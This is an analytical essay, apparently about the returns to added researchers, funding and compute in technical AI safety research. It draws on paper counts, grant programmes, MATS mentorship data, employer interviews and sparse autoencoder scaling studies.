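An elasticity (*a*) of 3.95 is not credible. The earlier estimates for research in general ran from 0.10 to 0.85. At 3.95, each new researcher would add about four times as many papers as the average existing researcher produces, and a tenfold increase in staff would multiply the number of papers by almost 9,000.

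Other reasonable choices of data give equally strange answers.

| Measure of output, 2022 to 2025 | Growth in output | Growth in staff | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference safety papers | × 15.5 | × 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Safety's share of conference papers | × 6.3 | × 2.0 | 2.7 |
| All safety preprints | × 8.9 | × 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Conference safety papers, staff from the 2025 list only | × 15.5 | × 1.54 | 6.3 |
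| Interpretability preprints, interpretability organisations only | × 8.1 | × 2.1 | 2.8 |

The preprint figures come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which finds 427 safety preprints in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025. The fourth row takes staff counts for both years from the 2025 list. Under the assumption that organisations never change size, that list already has about 400 people in 2022, so the staff count rises by only about half. The last row relies on the same assumption, so it shows Anthropic with 40 interpretability staff in both years.

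### Where the extra papers came from

If the true value of *a* is 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by 1.4, and a further 11-fold increase has to come from something else.

Part of the growth in safety papers comes from larger conferences. The three conferences accepted 4,998 papers in 2022 and 12,249 in 2025. If safety had kept its 2022 share, it would have grown from 48 papers to about 118, a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 4.5 to explain. Adjusting for conference growth in this way may overcorrect. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so the conferences grew because people submitted more papers, and some of the extra safety submissions may be real output from the staff McAleese counted.

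The headcount never included many of the authors. The tracker's makers searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve (16%). Even the linked papers include some by university groups whose only connection is a grant.

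If the whole fall in the linked share took place between 2022 and 2025, only a factor of 1.3 would remain unexplained. Applied in full, these two corrections alone reduce the implied *a* from 3.95 to 0.84, just inside the range of the earlier estimates. But they may not apply in full, because the fall in the linked share covers seven years and starts from nine papers. Small changes in these assumptions would change *a* a lot, so 0.84 is no better an estimate than 3.95.

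Relabelling accounts for some of the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and is now a standard step in building commercial chatbots. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds 25 preprints on it and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Alignment training, the subfield closest to this work, is the second largest in the tracker, with 457 papers. An engineer who improves a chatbot this way can now add to the safety total without changing fields, and nobody can tell from an abstract whether an author has started working on a different problem or is only using different terms.

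Publication lag does not change *a*, because staff grew at a steady 21% a year and so grew by the same proportion from 2021 to 2024 as from 2022 to 2025. The lag matters more when explaining sudden jumps, such as the rise from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024. Those 370 papers mostly reflect decisions people made in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when interest in AI was rising everywhere.

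Headcounts also leave out the labour that AI tools add. Silva reports using Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, plan the structure, edit and revise text, and help review code and results. Such help was barely available in 2022. If it raised output equally across machine learning, the correction for conference size already removes its effect. If safety researchers adopted it sooner or gained more from it, part of the remaining growth is due to these tools.

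Using publication counts to measure returns assumes that papers measure progress, an assumption many alignment researchers would reject. Arb Research, which reviews the field's work by agenda, admits that its list mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

### When the money arrived

Yearly totals for papers and staff both climb steadily, so it is hard to tell from them how much added researchers contribute. Large grants could help measure this because they arrive on known dates. Three large public calls for alignment research have opened since late 2023.

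On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could receive between $100,000 and $2 million. The named topics included interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, and applicants needed no experience in alignment. The programme also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

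On 6 February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest charitable funder, published the next call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which was four times as large as the previous one. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The call covered 21 research areas and was open until 15 April. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

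The UK government launched *The Alignment Project*, a £15 million fund, on 30 July 2025. Contributions from partners had raised this to more than £27 million by 20 February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the project, received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It later said on the project's page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

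These sums are small beside what funders expect to give in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total at $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period, it has the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy rising from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The totals cover policy and other AI safety causes as well as technical research, and some are rough projections. For Longview, the compilers doubled the $177 million increase shown on its website in the first half of the year.

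Funding has also disappeared suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes as the main institutional backer of scalable oversight.

### Testing one agenda before and after a grant

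A standard way to use dated events like these is an interrupted time series. The analyst fits a trend to the period before the event, extends it, and checks whether later results depart from it. A common version for data that grow exponentially is

log(papers in year *t*) = α + β*t* + γ*D* + δ*D*(*t* − *T*) + error

*T* is the year of the event, and *D* is 0 before *T* and 1 from *T* on. α and β describe the trend before the event, γ is the immediate jump, and δ is the change in the growth rate.

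Interpretability preprints show how comparing output with an earlier trend can mislead. From 2020 to 2023, their number grew by about 50% a year, a trend that predicts roughly 190 papers in 2024 and 290 in 2025. The actual numbers were 257 and 657. Someone using this comparison to measure the effect of the OpenAI grants of December 2023 could conclude that the grants had more than doubled interpretability output within two years.

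That is very unlikely. If the programme had spent its whole budget on its own $150,000 fellowships, it would have paid for 66 students for one year, across every topic it covered. There are also only two years of data after the event, so a jump and a new growth rate can fit both points exactly, leaving no data to test whether the departure is noise.

In May 2024 Anthropic published the millions of latents it had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, and in July Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of trained sparse autoencoders. Either could have drawn in researchers or lowered their costs without any grant.

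A comparison series is meant to account for such shocks when they affect the whole field. Safety preprints are an imperfect comparison because they include interpretability preprints and because the grants also funded other safety topics. Interpretability preprints grew 23% more than safety preprints overall from 2023 to 2025, but 9% less if the comparison starts in 2022. With so few yearly points, whether the grants seem to have helped depends on the starting year.

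More frequent data would solve part of this problem. arXiv records the submission date of every preprint, so anyone could count interpretability preprints by month and have dozens of data points before and after an event. Scalable oversight may produce too few papers for monthly counts to be much use.

The lack of data on inputs is a bigger obstacle. An analyst would need to know how many people worked on the agenda each month and how much compute they used, but McAleese's list has only one staff figure per organisation and nothing on compute. Grants also tend to pay for both inputs together, as the OpenAI fellowship did. A clear jump in papers after such a grant would show the return to money, but not whether the added researchers or the added compute produced it.

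Grants fund only a small part of interpretability research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* could trace only about $1 million in grants specifically to the agenda, while Goodfire alone raised $50 million from investors in one round, and Anthropic pays for its own team. A better event to study would be a company suddenly doubling either its interpretability staff or their compute while leaving the other unchanged, provided it published the date and the numbers.

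Cuts can be used to estimate returns, as grants can. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is better suited to this than any of the grant calls because it had a precise date and affected scalable oversight more than other agendas. However, researchers continued much of the team's work in other projects. To estimate the effect on scalable oversight, someone would have to find out where the team's members went and how much compute they had there.

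The funding increase planned for 2026 is large enough that it might show up even in yearly data. But it reaches many agendas at once, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison, and it comes as AI agents take over more of the research work. If the number of papers jumped in 2027, an analyst would have to separate the effect of the funding from that of the agents, and the published figures don't break down funding or agent use by agenda.

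## Evidence from mentorship programmes and employers

Mentorship programmes place newcomers with established researchers for a few months. They seem to be a cleaner test of what added researchers contribute than yearly totals of papers and staff, because organisers announce how many people they admit and when, and anyone can track what those people later publish.

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has released the most figures. It runs 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley and London, and fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. While recruiting for autumn 2026, MATS said it had trained more than 500 people.

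Even the programme's largest cohort adds little to the field's labour. If the 120 fellows of summer 2026 worked 12 weeks each, they supplied about 28 person-years, under 5% of a year's work by the 600 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the field's yearly totals, so the evidence has to come from tracking the fellows themselves.

For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute, as well as housing and food. The fellows' results will therefore reflect the combined return to a researcher and a compute budget.

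### What alumni reported

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently. During or since the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

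A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. The true share of alumni who had published would be 31% if none of those 85 had published anything and 85% if all of them had. The same calculation for the share working in alignment gives a range of 36% to 90%.

MATS now says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, close to the 78% in the survey, but the two sources disagree about how many went to build more capable AI. One of the 72 survey respondents chose that description and 56 chose alignment work, while MATS's long-term career data show about 8 alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. People who left safety may have been less willing to reply to the survey, or later cohorts may have made different choices.

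In the same survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In response to another question, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made the work much better.

The report combines "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. If every such answer meant "certainly", and the 78% applies to those who published, about 53 in every 100 alumni would have a publication because of MATS (0.68 × 0.78). The real number is lower, but the survey does not show by how much. It also relies on alumni guessing what they would have done without MATS.

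Among the alumni who responded, 82% said peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Sixty-three percent met a research collaborator. If these ratings are accurate, putting researchers together makes each of them more productive, whereas duplicated work has the opposite effect and pushes λ below one.

### Who would have done the research anyway

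MATS chooses people who are already close to being researchers. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams (a forum username) and Carson Jones of MATS explain that ten weeks is too short to train someone from scratch, so the program relies heavily on choosing the right applicants. They find it more reliable to admit people who are "90 percent of the way there". Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has written that many rejected applicants are also very proficient, and that some have already done AI safety research.

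MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done without the programme. Of those fellows, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done alignment research with a mentor, so more than a third would have been working on alignment anyway. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

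The summer 2023 fellows could give more than one answer to a similar question, and half said they would have done independent research. Only 17 of the 60 answered an optional question about how useful their alternative summer would have been. Nine said "somewhat less" useful than MATS, and eight said "much less".

None of these evaluations has a comparison group. Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cut-off would provide one.

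The mentors' assessments do not fill the gap, because they are predictions about the mentors' own trainees. In winter 2023–24, mentors evaluated 56 fellows and thought 77% could write a first-author paper at a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. Employers have since told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

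The conference tracker provides an outside measure of output. It lists one lead organisation for each safety paper it can link to the field's institutions. MATS has the most papers with 48, ahead of the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

The ranking depends heavily on the tracker's rules. The tracker credits a company only if the company's own authors lead the paper, but it can credit a fellowship programme for a mention in the acknowledgements. A paper by a fellow with a supervisor at Google DeepMind therefore usually counts for MATS. When the tracker counts every affiliation instead, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

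MATS's *Winter 2024* page credits 14 papers to the winter 2023–24 cohort. Nine have one of that winter's mentors as a co-author, and two more have a mentor from the previous summer. Some of the ideas probably came from mentors too, since in summer 2023 about a quarter of fellows picked a project from a list or worked on one that a mentor assigned. About another quarter had complete control over their research direction.

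A mentor's involvement weakens the evidence to a degree that depends on what the mentor would otherwise have done. If the mentor had the idea but no time to pursue it, the fellow supplied the missing labour, and the paper is good evidence that the agenda was labour-limited. If the mentor would have written the paper anyway, the fellow added much less. In a MATS survey from winter 2023–24, 74% of the mentors who replied said mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and 26% said they would have spent some of that time on projects they had no room for during the programme.

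A few papers account for most of the citations. One of the 14, on language models that favour their own writing when they act as judges, has 449 citations, 45% of the group's total, while the median paper has 17. With output this uneven, one extra success could make a cohort look twice as productive as the last, and it would take many cohorts to detect a modest change in the return to added fellows.

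Counting papers leaves out some of the largest effects. One respondent to the alumni survey wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says almost the same in MATS's advertisement for summer 2026. If he is right, Apollo's founding may matter more than the publications of the rest of his cohort.

Other programmes provide less evidence. SPAR, which is remote, unpaid and open to part-timers, recently accepted about 300 people in one batch, roughly three times as many as MATS. A MATS staff member would bet that SPAR participants' average research impact is significantly lower, but concedes that there may be plenty of confounders. In a discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a commenter found only eight papers on a list covering the camp's work since 2018, but argued that paper counts hardly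 track the quality of such programmes.

### Mentors as the scarce input

Christiano expected a shortage of mentors to slow the field's growth, and in 2023 and 2024 MATS described mentor time as its bottleneck. Its later cohorts make this harder to believe. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 7 mentors and its *Summer 2026* page lists 100, while the number of fellows grew only about fourfold. The *Summer 2025* page falls in between.

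| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

A ratio of 1.2 does not mean that each fellow has their own mentor, since several mentors can share a project in the largest group, which Anthropic researchers help run. The minimum in 2026 is still an hour of a mentor's time each week.

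More people now want to mentor than MATS can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit about 80. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Money was clearly part of what limited admissions in earlier years. In winter 2023–24, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it admit about 18 more people.

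Still, a long list of willing mentors may contain few good ones. Alumni got less from mentors who had little time or experience. MATS may be turning mentors away because it cannot pay for their fellows or because it thinks the mentors would add little, and the acceptance rate alone does not show which.

In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. A mentor who gives four fellows the minimum of an hour a week each spends 40 hours over ten weeks, and the fellows do about 1,600 hours of research. This is worthwhile even if an hour of the mentor's time is worth 30 hours of a fellow's. But some mentors give far more than the minimum, and they also have to choose among applicants and read drafts.

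MATS's totals show no fall in output per fellow as its cohorts grew. It reported more than 150 papers from 446 fellows when recruiting for summer 2026, and more than 200 papers from over 500 fellows when recruiting for the autumn, a rise from about 0.34 papers per fellow to about 0.40. Output per fellow should have fallen if mentors were spread too thinly or if the best applicants had already come through.

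These are averages over every cohort since the start, and the early fellows have had years longer to publish. MATS has also become much more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Stronger fellows could keep output per head steady even as the return to adding a researcher of fixed ability fell. A better test would count each cohort's papers within a fixed period, such as 18 months from its start, which is possible because MATS lists papers by cohort.

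People who know the programme disagree about whether the fellows have become stronger. MATS staff point to improvements in coding tests, mentor ratings and job placements. One critic, who hires for an organisation in the same community, thinks the median fellow has got steadily worse, because many can run machine-learning experiments but cannot explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A MATS staff member disputes that many fellows cannot explain this, but agrees that many mentors now care mainly about research execution and sees this as a good thing. A mentor in the same discussion said that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that produce something to show, even when mentors would rather they spent the time thinking.

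### What employers say they need

Employers can say directly whether they would hire more people. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* draws on 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, mostly with senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, connectors come up with new conceptual approaches, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

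Safety teams at the large AI companies had a large backlog of experiments, so they mostly wanted experienced iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted them too, while those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. Hardly anyone wanted connectors, partly because most small organisations were founded by a connector and exist to pursue that person's ideas.

This is weaker support for the view that alignment is labour-limited than it first appears. A reader commented that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation with a fixed agenda will want people to carry it out, whether or not the agenda is good. One interviewee said that another person with big ideas would be welcome only if the ideas were really good, since plenty of people already had bad ones, and someone who thinks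 the field is idea-limited would agree.

Another reader objected that returns should fall as more people work on one direction. If 100 people already work on interpretability, the reader argued, they have probably solved the easiest problems, so more iterators would add less. One of the authors replied that many interviewees had asked for something like fifty extra iterators, ten amplifiers to run their teams and only one or two connectors. The author thought each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money, and would raise the reader's figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude.

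The interviews cannot support a number that high. Even a hundredfold increase would put 10,000 people in one agenda, about 17 times as many as McAleese found in all of technical AI safety in 2025. A backlog shows that there is more to do, but the hundredth experiment on the list may be worth far less than the first. A manager asked about vacancies also has little reason to think about what a potential hire could do elsewhere.

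The author did accept that returns to more of the same kind of researcher diminish, and claimed that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would get more done in interpretability than thirty iterators. That implies very strong complementarity between the roles. If output from iterators alone rises with the square root of their number (an *a* of 0.5), thirty produce about 2.4 times as much as five. The amplifier and the connector would then have to multiply the five iterators' output by more than 2.4. Nobody has tested the claim, but if true, it would explain how hiring could bring poor returns in an agenda with plenty of work to do.

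In the same discussion, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team considered managers its most important hire at the time and expected management capacity to limit its growth. The commenter added that the team could not have extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet without research engineers. The author estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and so is worth two and a half to five employees, provided the team could not otherwise have hired them. About 18 months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd still named amplifiers as the field's easiest gap to fill.

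MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them and so hired only people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, also describes the newcomers as already arriving.

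The surplus of mentors at MATS and the shortage of supervisors at organisations are compatible. A mentor commits to a few hours a week for one summer, while an employer has to supervise a new hire for years and deal with the consequences of a mistake.

*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that agendas such as AI control and scalable oversight could absorb more people with high returns, in response to the objection that there are too few good ideas to employ talent at scale. This fits Teichman's findings if the new founders also bring supervisors.

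MATS has a stake in these conclusions because it trains researchers and both reports include appeals for donations. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS chose whom to interview.

His interviewees also expected AI to change whom they need to hire. Senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted poor code that someone had to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. If they are right, the results of MATS's early cohorts will overstate what another junior researcher adds now.

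## What more compute buys in sparse autoencoder research

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unlike grants and mentorship programmes, lets us separate the return to compute from the return to people. A team can train the same SAE design at several sizes on the same data, changing little except the compute, and measure what improves. No other alignment agenda has come as close to an experiment on *b*, the elasticity for compute.

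Most of these studies measure progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations, but a more accurate reconstruction may not help anyone understand the model.

### Training an SAE

An SAE takes its input from one spot in a language model, usually the output of one layer. For every token, it multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights to get a score for each latent, then sets nearly all the scores to zero. Each latent also has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. The SAE reconstructs the activation by multiplying each remaining score by its latent's direction and adding up the results. Training repeats this over millions or billions of tokens, adjusting the weights to shrink the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original.

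In earlier designs, the penalty on large scores also shrank the scores that mattered. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest scores and discards the rest. This lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly. The team trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and smaller models built like GPT-4. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

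The reported error is normalised, meaning the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction is divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average. At 0.3, the reconstruction accounts for 70% of the variation in the activations. The error doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of any latent.

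### A scaling law with a floor

For GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the error of an SAE with *n* latents, *k* of them active at a time:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The part containing *n* is the reducible error, which shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The rest is a floor that depends only on *k*. With 32 active latents, the formula becomes

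error = 1.49 × *n*^(−0.163) + 0.199

Each doubling of *n* multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−0.163), or 0.893, a cut of about 11%. The floor stays where it is.

| Latents | Reducible error | Total error | Training compute (1 million latents = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,000) | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.03 |
| 2^20 (1 million) | 0.157 | 0.356 | 1 |
| 2^24 (17 million) | 0.100 | 0.299 | 97 |
| 2^28 (268 million, extrapolated) | 0.064 | 0.263 | 9,400 |

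The compute column is an estimate. The compute needed to process each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents, *n*, and Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 grows as about *n*^0.65. Total training compute therefore grows as about *n*^1.65, excluding the compute used to run GPT-4 itself. Using 16 times as many latents takes about 97 times as much compute and reduces the total error by 16%.

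The return on added compute is poor when measured by total error, but higher by other measures. Between 1 million and 17 million latents, doubling the compute lowers total error by about 2.6%, an elasticity of about 0.04. The elasticity is about 0.1 if only reducible error counts. Doubling the compute also gives 52% more latents, an elasticity of 0.6. All three figures come from the same SAEs, so researchers could call the agenda compute-limited if they want a bigger catalogue of concepts, or stuck if they want an accurate copy of the model's activations.

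Letting more latents be active at once lowers the error with much less compute than widening the SAE. By the same formula, going from 32 active latents to 128 lowers the error of an SAE with 1 million latents from 0.356 to 0.277, a bigger improvement than widening it sixteenfold. However, anyone explaining what the model did on a given token then has four times as many latents to read.

Better training methods can also substitute for compute. In large SAEs, many latents die, meaning they stop activating. Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no precautions. After they changed the starting weights and added a term to the training loss to revive dead latents, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic had obtained from an SAE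 twice the size. The comparison is rough because the two SAEs were trained on different models.

Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly for these models as SAE width increased. If a team kept its SAE budget constant while its company trained larger models, its SAEs would have higher error.

### What the missing part costs

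An error of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself, so Gao and colleagues also measured its effect on GPT-4. They replaced the activations at that layer with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model as usual. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A more common score compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. But even a poor reconstruction scores well, because zeroing out a layer's output wrecks a language model.

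In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that readers outside the field did not realise how bad SAE reconstructions were. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He added that tracing a circuit requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further. Leo Gao basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thought this seemed true but cautioned that converting a loss into compute requires a scaling curve that is hard to get right.

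### Why the error might stop falling

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but they added one because the formula fit much better with it. They suggested that some of the activation might be noise or have a structure that SAEs cannot represent.

Gao and colleagues had fitted the formula at a single layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) examined 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent on width varied widely between layers. It was low in the middle and final layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, at close to the value Gao and colleagues had found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma in this respect, OpenAI happened to choose one of the layers where widening an SAE helps most, and the worked example above is optimistic for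 many of the others.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the activations. Each activation has thousands of numbers, but the activations that occur in practice lie near a surface that has far fewer dimensions and can be curved. An SAE that can use only *k* directions at a time approximates this surface with flat pieces. A flat piece fits a curved surface well near the point where they touch, but the gap grows with the square of the distance from that point and in proportion to the curvature.

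In the larger model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across 42 layers. Curvature also changes steadily with depth, so the association could have merely reflected each layer's position. The team tested this by holding out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicting their exponents. In both models, measures of geometry predicted them better than every formula based on depth alone.

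They then trained SAEs on points from each of 150 artificial surfaces, varying curvature and the number of dimensions independently. On all but the lowest-dimensional surfaces, the number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

The evidence for a floor in real models is weaker. Most layers in Gemma Scope have SAEs of only two widths, and two points are not enough to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could fit floors at only six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors, as predicted. Three layers would match a predicted order by chance one time in six, so both models would match by chance about one time in 36.

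One would expect a floor in an agenda limited by ideas. Adding latents stops helping, and more researchers training the same kind of SAE would reach the same limit. Progress would need a different method, perhaps one that uses curved pieces instead of flat ones.

But other causes could produce the same curve:

- If the remaining error is noise, no method can capture it and nobody needs to.
- If the widest SAEs did not train for long enough, the apparent floor is a shortage of compute. Training budgets in Gemma Scope varied with width, and Zaher and colleagues say their results describe that collection and not fully trained SAEs in general.
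- If the decline simply slows down in a way the formula does not capture, the fit may produce a floor that does not exist.

Some evidence suggests that the error is not pure noise. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping in an SAE's reconstruction harmed a model's predictions several times as much as a random error of the same size. The part the SAE misses therefore seems to contain something the model uses. However, this result applies to the whole error, not specifically to the floor.

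The floor also cannot be absolute, and Zaher and colleagues claim only that extra width removes the remaining error slowly over the sizes people can train. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reproduce every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, by having a separate latent for every possible activation. Such an SAE would be useless, because its dictionary would be as complicated as what it was supposed to explain. So even if someone had enough compute to drive the error to zero, that would not show that they understood the model.

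Training SAEs of five or six widths to completion at every layer of a model would provide more evidence, and would mostly take compute. A more direct test of whether progress is limited by a missing idea would be to invent an alternative to flat directions and check whether it gets below the fitted floor.

### The bill for Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind has published some of the best figures on the compute and storage needed to produce a collection of sparse autoencoders. For the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, it reported using about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and saving about 20 pebibytes of activations.

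Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters. The five Gemma 3 models it covers have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools for studying them have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models themselves. These figures do not convert directly into compute, but they give an idea of the scale.

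Much of the compute goes into training many SAEs on the same model. The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs at three places in every layer, with two widths and two levels of sparsity at each place, which makes 12 per layer. It also lists transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer computes instead of copying its output, and some SAEs at selected layers have up to a million latents. The paper acknowledges that such collections still require a lot of compute compared with simpler tools, such as probes, which detect a concept in a model, and steering vectors, which push its behaviour in some direction.

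For tools that span several layers, the obvious method needs compute that grows with the square of the number of layers. The team adapted code by Leo Gao that skips inactive latents, so the compute needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For a model with 20 layers, this could reduce compute by a factor of up to 20.

Much of the return on Google DeepMind's compute went to people outside the company. Zaher and colleagues studied Gemma Scope SAEs that they could not easily have trained themselves, and two of the best-known tests of whether SAEs are useful also used SAEs from Gemma Scope. The compute made these outside researchers' labour more productive, a gain that a calculation based only on Google DeepMind's own publications would leave out.

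### Whether lower error made SAEs more useful

Reconstruction error is a proxy metric. The obvious check is to give wider SAEs a practical job and see whether they do it better.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing, which means training a simple classifier to read some fact from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the autoencoder latents whose activity differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on those. They compared the results with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

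The team selected the best method for each task on separate validation data, as a practitioner could, because choosing the best of many SAEs after seeing the test results would have overstated their performance. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the test scores. With plenty of data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average score. Including it did not help when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. In separate head-to-head comparisons, SAE probes also did worse than a standard classifier when some labels were wrong or the test examples differed from the training ones.

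The team tried SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that width was relatively unimportant to a probe's success, but that allowing more active latents helped. On this measure, using more compute to widen the SAEs brought a return close to zero.

That seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that probes generally improved as SAEs grew. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues used the single best latent for each concept, while Kantamneni and colleagues used up to 128. A wider dictionary is more likely to have one latent that closely matches a concept, but a probe that combines many latents does not need such a match.

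Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) got mixed results from a broader benchmark, *SAEBench*. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, then ran the same tests on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents.

| Measure | What it tests | Effect of greater width in Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | Better |
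| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active | Better |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent keeps responding to cases that have their own narrower latent | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier | Worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one category leaves the others intact | Worse |
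| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else | Depends heavily on the layer |

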